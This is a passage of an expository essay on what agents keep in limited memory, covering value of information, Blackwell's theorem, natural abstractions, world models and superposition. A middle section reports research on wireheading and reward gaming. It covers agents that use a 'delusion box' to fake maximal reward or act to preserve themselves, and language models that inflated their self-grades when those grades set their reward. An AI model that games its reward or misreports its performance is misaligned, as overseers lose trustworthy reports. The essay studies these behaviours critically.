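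We can't always find the value of such facts by averaging the goals into a single utility function. Suppose the forager will need either water or dry leaves tonight, with even odds, and can visit a hollow. If it needs water, the visit is worth 3 after rain and −3 otherwise. If it needs leaves, the values are reversed. Averaged over the two needs, a visit is worth 0 in any weather, so rain seems irrelevant. But the forager will know what it needs before it decides whether to go, and a record of the rain then earns it 1.5 on average. The correct value of a summary $M$ takes the best action separately for each goal $g$:

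$$V(M)=\sum_g P(g)\sum_m P(m)\,\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[U_g(X,a)\mid M=m\big].$$

A fact that serves many unlikely goals can be worth more than one that serves a single likely goal, and agents with different current goals may all have reason to keep it.

Psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s argued about whether animals learn such facts. Simon concluded that animals learn about whatever gets their attention, with or without a reward, as long as they can see the results of their actions. A hungry rat can learn where in a maze it gets a shock, because the shock interrupts its search for food. But a hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt, so it should learn less. Facts that carry almost no reward or punishment get attention mainly when no other need is pressing. By this account, a starving forager learns little about rain, even if it will be thirsty tomorrow.

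An agent could also postpone the choice by keeping everything for a short time and discarding most of it once it knows what matters. *Reward conditioning may not have an effect on category-specific memory* describes a proposed mechanism of this kind in people, in which memory briefly holds events that seem unimportant in case a later experience makes them matter. *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward* reported evidence for it. People explored mazes containing objects, and a reward improved their memory, tested a day later, for objects they had seen shortly before it. The effect was stronger when they rested longer after the maze.

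Other evidence makes it doubtful that people can reliably strengthen a particular memory after learning that it was valuable. Koevoet and Postma (2024), in *Is there selective retroactive memory enhancement in humans?*, combined 14 experiments and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. After they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the average fell to 0.02, and the data favoured no effect by about three to one.

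A designer can also give an artificial agent a drive to learn things it doesn't yet need. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) proposes to reward an agent for how much its latest learning improved its predictions of recent observations. The agent would get no reward from random noise, which it can't learn to predict, or from patterns it already knows. The more it observed, acted, computed and stored, the more its reward would be reduced. Csaky's draft is a research plan, so it doesn't show whether such agents would keep facts that later goals require.

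### When a belief is pleasant

People may also care about their beliefs apart from how they act on them. Someone can enjoy looking forward to a holiday or dread a medical result. Suppose the forager gets extra comfort equal to $b$ times the probability it assigns to the predator being far away. It doesn't know where the food is, so if it forages, it picks a side at random.

An honest Bayesian forager updates its probabilities correctly on whatever it sees. If it looks for the predator, it has comfort $b$ on the 90% of days when the predator is far and none on the others, for an average of $0.9b$. If it doesn't look, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the predator being far every day and again gets $0.9b$. Not looking gives it no more comfort on average, because a Bayesian's updated probabilities average out to the original one. Looking also raises the payoff from its actions from 0 to 2.25,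 so the honest forager looks however large $b$ is.

Now suppose its memory always records "far" and the forager believes the record. It has comfort $b$ every day and forages every day. Picking a side blindly earns 2.5 on average when the predator is far and loses 47.5 when it is near, so its actions earn

$$0.9\times2.5-0.1\times47.5=-2.5.$$

The false memory is better than the honest one only if

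$$-2.5+b>2.25+0.9b,\quad\text{or}\quad 0.1b>4.75,\quad\text{or}\quad b>47.5.$$

The two memories differ only on days when a predator is near. On those days, the false record adds $b$ in comfort and loses 47.5 from foraging.

Milder distortion can be much more attractive. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker argued that people gain from being slightly too optimistic, because they enjoy looking forward more and their decisions suffer little. The forager hides whenever it puts the chance of a predator above 5%, so when it sees one, it could convince itself that the chance is only just over 5% and still hide.

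| Memory | Payoff from actions | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 0 | 0.9$b$ |
| Records the truth | 2.25 | 0.9$b$ |
| Plays down predators but still hides | 2.25 | almost 0.995$b$ |
| Always records "far" | −2.5 | $b$ |

Playing down the danger beats honesty for any positive $b$, but always recording "far" beats playing it down only if $b$ is above about 950.

Both kinds of distortion fail if the forager knows how its memory works. If it knows that the record is always "far", it learns nothing from the record. It goes back to a probability of 0.9 that the predator is far, hides every day and loses 2.25 without gaining any comfort. Even a memory that records only half of the nearby predators as "far" is useless to such a forager. A record of "far" then leaves a 5.3% chance that a predator is near, which is enough to make the forager hide.

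In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model people who can try to forget bad news about their own ability but know that they do this. These people therefore treat a lack of bad memories as weaker evidence of their ability. Besides providing comfort, forgetting can help someone who tends to give up too early, because overconfidence may lead them to persist longer and so do better.

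The result for the honest Bayesian depends on comfort being proportional to probability. If comfort is instead $b$ times the square root of the probability, not looking yields $0.949b$ while looking still yields $0.9b$. An honest forager would avoid looking if $b$ were above about 46. This may be why some people decline medical tests. In Wilson's model, however, limited memory alone can lead people to disregard bad news, so those who do so aren't necessarily protecting a pleasant belief.

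### The delusion box

An artificial agent has a similar incentive if its score depends on what it observes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can choose a function $d$, and it receives $d(o)$ instead of the true observation $o$. The paper considers four ideal agents with unlimited computing power.

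| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it receives | Yes, to show the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Yes, to show the goal as reached |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Yes, to show something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

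The reinforcement-learning agent can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average of $\bar r$ without the box, it starts at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 67% for an average reward of 0.5. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly because the box hides the part of the world the agent has most to learn about.

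To use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they lose accurate information about the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only needs to change its reward and can leave everything else accurate. It resembles a forager with two memories, one that always reads "far" for comfort and another that it uses to decide when to hide. For any positive $b$, such a forager gets $2.25+b$, which is more than it would get with only an accurate memory.

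The reinforcement-learning agent can also use accurate information. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment can rewrite the agent's program, which would end its supply of maximum reward. They argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It has reason to track threats to itself, but not the task its designers had in mind.

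According to the discussion site LessWrong (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrated the problem in a grid world where one tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as about 10¹⁶.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the trouble comes from defining utility over observations. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of the world from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the states $z$ that the model says the world may have been in:

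$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(h,z).$$

In Hibbard's main example, the world contains three yes-or-no variables that follow a cycle, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. It can set its own observations to any values, but then it can't notice disruptions, and its guesses about the third variable get worse. Hibbard proves that the agent doesn't alter its observations.

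Hibbard's agent is in effect the honest Bayesian, and a forager that cares about what actually happens to it would reason the same way. Suppose the forager has a box that makes every day look free of predators. If it switches the box on, it knows that what it sees is no longer evidence. It still puts the chance of a predator at 10%, so it hides every day and loses 2.25.

Hibbard offers two examples but doesn't prove the result for all such agents. If the world is completely predictable, an agent that has learned its rules no longer needs to observe it, so it loses nothing by using the delusion box. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as keeping John Smith healthy requires the agent to find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. A wrong model can be dangerous even without the box, and in *Wireheading, the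 Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

The reply also relies on the agent remembering that it used the box. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. A forager that switched on the box and then forgot doing so would take the false readings as real. It wouldn't choose this by its present standard, because it can foresee the harm, but an accident could have the same effect.

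More recently, researchers have tested whether language models manipulate their own reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin with a simple version of the argument. If an agent can always manipulate its reward to get the maximum of 1, while honest work earns at most $r<1$ per step, then manipulation is better by at least $1-r$, however much the agent values future reward.

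They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it also graded its answer, but its reward depended on an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it gave no grade.

The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 for the model that gave no grades. Its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, and by about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward. For film reviews, the inflation with rewarded grades was about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades.

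The comparison between conditions is good evidence that rewarding the grades caused the extra inflation, because the models had the same instructions in both. The size of the remaining overconfidence is harder to interpret, because the accuracy score for summaries measures word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can score low. The experiment also doesn't show that the models understood the link between grades and reward, since training makes any rewarded output more common. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if it recognises that people use them to decide whether to deploy it.

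## Whether agents with different goals keep the same summaries

The forager that tracks food, rain and a predator gains nothing from tracking the rain. Suppose a second agent lives in the same place and dries hay. Its reward for working outdoors is 2 on a dry day and −2 on a wet one, its reward for staying in is 0, and predators ignore it. With two memory states, the hay dryer should record only whether it is raining, which gives it an average reward of 1.

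| What both agents keep | States | Forager's average payoff | Hay dryer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predator | 2 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Rain | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Predator and, if there is none, rain | 3 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| Predator and, if there is none, food side | 3 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Rain, predator and, if there is none, food side | 6 | 3.6 | 1 |

The two agents live in the same world and have the same budget, but their goals differ. Because rain and predators are independent, the agents' best two-state summaries share no information, and each summary is useless to the other agent.

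### When one summary is better for every goal

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one summary is at least as good as another whatever the agent wants. The essay *Natural Abstraction* gives a short proof. Let $M$ and $N$ be two summaries of the situation $X$. Then $M$ is at least as good as $N$ for every utility function if and only if an agent that has $M$ can produce $N$ from it without looking at $X$ again. The agent may add noise on the way. In symbols, there must be a random rule $G$ such that

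$$P(n\mid x)=\sum_m G(n\mid m)\,P(m\mid x)\quad\text{for every } n \text{ and } x.$$

For example, suppose one agent reads the sky correctly 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, whatever the weather. If the first agent reversed one record in eight at random, its records would be right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time, just like the second agent's. The first agent's original records are therefore at least as useful as the second's for every goal.

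One direction of the proof is easy. An agent that can produce $N$ from $M$ can act as if it had only $N$, so having $M$ never leaves it worse off than having $N$.

For the other direction, suppose the agent can't produce $N$ from $M$. Let each possible action be naming one of $N$'s states. With $N$, the agent can always name the right state, but it can't reproduce that behaviour with $M$. We can represent each plan as a point in space whose coordinates are the probabilities of every action in every situation. The plans available with $M$ form a convex shape, because an agent can mix any two plans at random. The plan of naming $N$'s state lies outside this shape, so a flat surface separates them. The direction perpendicular to that surface assigns a number to every pair of situation and action. Adjusted for how likely each situation is, these numbers are a utility function for which $N$ is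 strictly better than $M$.

The hay dryer's payoffs are a utility function of this kind, since they reward an agent for information that the predator summary lacks.

For non-random summaries, Blackwell's condition holds exactly when one partition refines the other. Two different partitions into two groups never refine each other, so no two-state summary is best for every goal. A summary that is better for every goal must reveal at least as many bits as the other, but a summary that reveals more bits can still be worse for some goals, as the rain summary is for the forager.

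### Goals that concern the same part of the world

Blackwell's theorem leaves so much room for disagreement because it allows every possible goal. One way to get more agreement is to consider only goals about a particular system.

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970 and took it to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible has to act deterministically. An agent that takes the same action in every state also acts deterministically, even though it doesn't model anything.

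John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, later proposed a repaired version called the Gooder Regulator Theorem. *Natural Abstraction* restates it as a result about summaries. Suppose that payoffs depend only on the agent's action and on some system $S$, which the agent can't see directly, and that the agent observes $X$. Then the smallest summary that is best for every such goal merges two observations exactly when

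$$P(S\mid x)=P(S\mid x').$$

Suppose all goals depend only on whether a predator is near. The chance of this is 30% after either a snapped twig or a bird's alarm call, and 10% after silence. No agent needs to tell the twig from the call, but some would do worse if they merged the twig with silence. For instance, an action that yields 4 if a predator is near and −1 otherwise has an expected value of 0.5 after a twig and −0.5 after silence.

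The internal state can be a bare label such as "state 2" instead of these probabilities, as long as the agent's decision rule reflects what the label implies about the predator. But if agents have fewer states than there are different probabilities to distinguish, those with different goals again prefer different summaries.

### Agreement that changes with memory

*Natural Abstraction* gets agreement at smaller sizes by adding a common world, where actions lead to outcomes in the same way for every agent and goals concern only the outcomes. One of its examples works like a store with a lock that changes every day. Each day has one of four colours and one of five shapes, and all 20 combinations are equally likely. An agent orders any item and enters either a colour code or a shape code. If the code matches the day's colour or shape, the agent gets the item, except that colour codes fail 1%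 of the time. Otherwise it gets nothing.

| What the agent keeps | States | Chance of getting the item |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, with two shapes merged | 4 | 80% |
| Colour | 4 | 99% |
| One of the shapes and, on other days, colour | 5 | 99.2% |
| Shape | 5 | 100% |

Agents with the same number of memory states should keep the same summary, whichever item they want. With four states they should record the colour, and with five they should record the shape. Colour and shape are independent, so an agent that goes from four states to five should stop tracking everything it tracked before. Two agents with the same goal, one with four states and the other with five, would have no information in common.

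In another of the essay's worlds, agents limited to four states all choose the same summary, whatever their goals. They disagree from five states to thirteen and agree again at fourteen. In the middle range, each agent prefers to use its extra states on the situations that matter most for its own favourite outcome. The disagreement is mild, because all the best summaries refine the shared four-state one and the extra states add little to the payoff. If real environments were like this, agents with very different goals would share a core set of distinctions. However, these worlds were built to behave this way, so they show that such agreement is possible but not how common it is.

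The essay also links shared summaries to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as money or safety. It treats choosing a summary as an agent's first move and acting as its second, so a summary that makes more outcomes attainable is useful in the same way as money. Suppose one summary lets an agent bring about either of two outcomes, and another lets it bring about only a third outcome. If we draw the agent's goal at random without favouring any outcome, the first summary is better two times out of three. The essay proves a general version of this result for cases where the outcomes attainable with one summary include several relabelled copies of those attainable with another.

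But real goals favor some outcomes over others. Foragers evolved a strong preference for eating over being eaten, and a designer who wants the third outcome will build an agent that keeps the summary for it. The result is therefore better evidence about agents whose goals we know nothing about than about any particular pair of agents.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of agents in the same environment will come to use roughly the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away from it. For example, someone planning a picnic in the shade of a tree needs to know roughly how big the tree is, but not where each of its cells lies. If the hypothesis is true, people have a better chance of finding their own concepts inside an AI system.

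One objection is that agents with different goals may keep different summaries when compression is lossy. A lossless code lets the reader recover everything, so the best one depends only on how common each message is. A lossy code leaves something out, and what it should leave out depends on what the reader wants. Even a summary of everything relevant far away may be too big for a small agent, which then has to cut it further. The forager would cut information about the rain, while the agent drying hay would cut information about the predator.

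Alfred Harwood raised a related objection in *Abstractions are not Natural* with a thought experiment. An agent sees a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels and can move a cursor to flip any of them. One such agent, System A, gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Another, System B, gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square.

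An agent with plenty of memory could store the right colour for each of the 36 pixels and would need no abstraction. If both systems must use short programs, Harwood expects A to sort pixels into top and bottom, and B to sort them into rim and inner square. These groupings are as unrelated as the forager's summary and the hay dryer's, since the inner square covers 8 of the 18 pixels in each half. If A used B's grouping, it could get at most 18 of its 36 points, the same as if it made the whole grid black.

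Harwood concludes that agents share abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, limits and goals. For example, an agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. These four conditions bring the claim that agents share abstractions close to the trivial claim that identical agents think alike.

Wentworth replied in the comments under the essay that agents do need to share an environment but don't need similar senses, although agents with different senses may need to be more capable before they converge. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they found the concept useful once their science had advanced. Wentworth also accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if capable agents with different goals or limits failed to converge, provided those goals call for general-purpose abilities.

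The reply rests on the claim that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A narrow agent uses some of them, and a general one needs nearly all. People near the equator may have no concept of snow, but if they moved north they would acquire the usual concept rather than a slightly different one. Wentworth accepts that an agent could simulate every particle instead, but this would take exponentially more computation.

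Harwood's game is a good counterexample to the claim that agents with the same world, senses and limits will group things alike even if their goals differ. It doesn't refute Wentworth's version of the claim, because neither system needs general abilities to play. The game also starts from a random grid, so no pixel carries information about any other, and there is nothing relevant far away to summarise. Another commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board. System A would then have reason to learn about the rim and the inner square, because this would help it predict what System B does.

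Wentworth's reply doesn't prove that the set of concepts is discrete, or that general ability forces agents to use it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. This fits a discrete set of concepts. But babies have the same kind of brain and most of the same needs as the adults who teach them, so it doesn't show that the environment narrowed the possibilities. Defenders of the claim about general ability can also dismiss any agent without the expected concepts as not capable enough, unless they define capability without mentioning concepts.

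### What many goals force an agent to know

Richens and colleagues define competence for an agent that always sees the current state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the river, then drink", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent is competent if it achieves every goal up to depth $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

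They prove that the choices of such an agent reveal how its environment works. Let $p$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose shaking a bush brings down a berry 30% of the time. A forager can achieve its goal either by stepping left and then getting at most $k$ berries from 50 shakes, or by stepping right and then getting more than $k$. If the forager is competent, its first step shows which outcome is more likely. As we raise $k$, it switches from right to left at $k=15$, which gives 15/50, or 0.3, as an estimate of the chance of a berry. The goal has a depth of 101, with one step for the first move and two for each shake. If the forager never chooses wrongly, the formula limits the error in this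 estimate to 0.065. A failure rate of one half raises the limit to 0.092, and a depth of 10,001 with no failures lowers it to 0.0065.

This result depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if nothing definite about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how much better it is than the others.

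The range of goals matters because the proof needs goals about every transition. The berry goals don't test predictions about rain, so a forager that is competent only at those goals doesn't have to model the weather. Even an agent that is competent at a broad range of goals may miss rare events. If a hawk appears after one walk in a thousand, the limit on the error at a depth of 101 is 0.0045. This is larger than the hawk's probability of 0.001, so the agent's choices could be consistent with a world that has no hawks.

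Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition of competence. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, with failure rates below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't choose at random. For example, the forager could aim either for one berry from one shake or for a run of misses. If the chance of a berry is 30%, three misses in a row (34%) are more likely than one berry, but four in a row (24%) are less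 likely. From the forager's choices in these two cases, we can infer that the chance of a berry is between 0.276 and 0.318.

The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully see their environment, but it means less for them. The goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. After its first step, the agent in the proof can move at random and still do as well as possible, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

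For agents that do see their environment, the theorem supports part of Wentworth's reply. Two agents that are competent at all deep goals in the same world must make choices that reflect the same probabilities, whatever each wants. The theorem doesn't support the claim about a discrete set of abstractions, because agents can encode the same probabilities in many ways and the theorem takes the list of states as given. Richens and colleagues add that their result doesn't show how an agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it.

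The theorem also implies little about an agent whose memory is too small for an accurate model. Such an agent can't be competent at every deep goal, and which goals it gives up depends on what it wants. The hay dryer and the forager each have only one goal, so they don't have to know the same things.

### Concepts that one agent can translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell studied a narrower problem, which is when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know it. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out hers, whichever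 latent Bob uses. They prove that she can be sure exactly when her latent $\Lambda$ also satisfies

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0,$$

which means that either part alone is enough to determine it. They call this redundancy, and a latent with both properties is a natural latent.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent. Conditioning on $X_1$ trivially makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$. Redundancy is sufficient because any latent that makes the two parts independent, including Bob's, must contain all the information that appears in both.

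The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the details of regions far apart are nearly independent of each other.

Wentworth and Lorell also calculate how much the result weakens when redundancy is only approximate. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. If every bias is equally likely initially, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. By the theorem, any latent that fully explains what the batches have in common, such as the bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

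A natural latent doesn't always exist, and being able to translate a concept doesn't give an agent a reason to store it. Suppose puddles on the north and south sides of a valley both show whether it rained last night, and are otherwise unrelated. Last night's rain is then a natural latent for the puddles, but the forager has no use for it. If the forager can see which side has food from only one spot, that fact isn't a natural latent for observations from different places, but the forager should remember it. Wentworth and Lorell expect agents with limited bandwidth to use natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what two parts share. They offer this as an intuition, not a theorem, and it applies to agents that need to predict one part from the other.

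The agents must also make the same predictions, which separately trained systems rarely do exactly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies what happens when predictions differ slightly. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and gives probabilities for observations. Two ordinary transducers can behave identically and still differ so much internally that there is no simpler structure they both map onto, even approximately.

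Cifuentes found more agreement among restricted types of model. Linear transducers represent hidden states as points in a vector space and update them with linear maps. Suppose a linmodel of a process needs only finitely many dimensions. Any smallest linear model of a sufficiently similar process then maps onto the smallest linear model of the original, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes proved a similar result for predictive transducers, in which the current state, action and observation determine the next state. These proofs make shared structure more plausible in networks that contain small models of either type. Researchers have found some evidence of the predictive type, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found the linear type.

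### Whether trained networks represent things alike

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A network's representation of a picture or sentence is a list of numbers that it computes on the way to its output. They found that the more capable a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures.

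*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size had distorted some of this evidence. Many similarity scores rise by chance when networks use longer lists of numbers to represent each input. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs to choose from.

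To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison 200 times in their tests. They then set the zero point $\tau$ at a score that chance would rarely exceed and rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

or to zero if $s$ was below $\tau$. If shuffled captions reach 0.4, for example, a real score of 0.55 becomes 0.25.

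They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 pictures with text. The table shows the correlation between each type of similarity and the language model's capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The shapes of the two sets of points after alignment | 0.89 | 0.39 |
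| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the measures in this comparison differ in two ways at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores the size of distances, while the other measures are global and depend on it. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores the size of distances. It connects all the items in each network with the set of links that has the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two networks' trees share.

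Agreement on these links also grew with capability after the same correction. When You and colleagues required the lengths of the shared links to match closely, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened for both neighbours and trees. The networks therefore seem to share more than small neighbourhoods, but they agree mainly on which items are related and less on the distances between them. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes how researchers translated representations from one model to another without any matched examples, which suggests that the overall arrangements have more in common than these results imply.

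Models can have similar representations without having learned anything about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity of 0.864 among untrained models, but only 0.612 among trained ones. Without training, the similarity must come from the models' common design and the inputs they received. The paper concludes that language models share a way of representing their inputs but differ in how they reason about them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to.

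These tests are weak evidence that agents with different goals keep the same summaries. The vision and language models had different training objectives, but people produced or selected the pictures and text, and some of the vision models learned from captions. None of the networks had to give up one fact to keep another that was more useful for a goal such as eating or drying hay. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored. A more direct test would train agents with different goals in the same environment and vary how much each can remember. Varying memory matters because a single extra state can change what every agent should keep, as in the store with the changing lock.

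## Which features trained neural networks represent

The vision and language models in those comparisons each had a fixed number of internal dimensions, and training determined what those dimensions were used for. A training program gives the network an example, measures its error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many such steps, the network's internal state represents only some properties of the input.

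Researchers call the properties that a neural network represents features. For a language model, a feature might be that a word refers to a particular famous person. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a working one, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, one of its individual units, to representing.

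A feature's importance is the weight that errors about it carry in the loss. Its sparsity is the share of examples in which it is absent. A network has superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. Superposition causes interference, meaning that the presence of one feature makes others look slightly present. Superposition is possible because features correspond to directions in the network's internal space. At most $m$ directions in $m$ dimensions can all be at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with $m$.

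### A network that compresses and rebuilds

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers and then rebuild the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W$ is the encoder, $m$ is the budget, and the column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by importance $I_i$:

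$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2.$$

When the network has two dimensions to represent five features that are always present, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

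Without the ReLU, a network keeps only the $m$ most important features, however rare they are. Its loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises whenever two directions overlap. In a linear network, an extra feature that overlaps with others raises the second term at least as much as it lowers the first. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference, so two features that point in opposite directions don't interfere with each other as long as only one is present.

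### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. It has two features, the first with importance 1 and the second with importance $I\le1$, and each is present with probability $p=1-S$.

The network can keep only the first feature, with $W=[1,0]$, and always output the average value of the second. The loss is then $I$ times the variance of the second feature:

$$I\Big(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}\Big).$$

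Or it can store both, with $W=[1,-1]$, so that $h=x_1-x_2$. If only one feature is present, the sign of $h$ shows which one, and the network rebuilds it perfectly. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, then $h=0.5$ and the network returns 0.5 and 0, an error of 0.3 for each. The error for both is always the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the loss is

$$(1+I)\,\frac{p^2}{6}.$$

| Each feature is present | Importance of the second | Loss if only the first is kept | Loss if both share the dimension |
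|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

Sharing gives the lower loss when $p<4I/(2+5I)$. This threshold is 57% when the two features are equally important and 16% when the second is a tenth as important as the first. Dropping a feature adds loss roughly proportional to $p$, while collisions between two features add loss proportional to $p^2$, so sharing always gives the lower loss once the features are rare enough. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues found the same abrupt change in trained networks and compared it to a phase change in physics.

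*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for a network without the bias $b$. Such a network has an additional "confused feature" regime. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that narrow networks drop some features even when all of them are equally common and important, so the random details of training must determine which ones they keep. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

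### Capacity at the margin

A feature can also get part of a dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a network gives feature $i$ as

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, 0 if the network ignores it, and 1/2 for each member of the opposite pair above. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. When the loss is at its minimum, a little more capacity would lower it by the same amount whichever partly represented feature received it. The clinic divided bits among medicines by the same principle, but here no feature can use more than one dimension.

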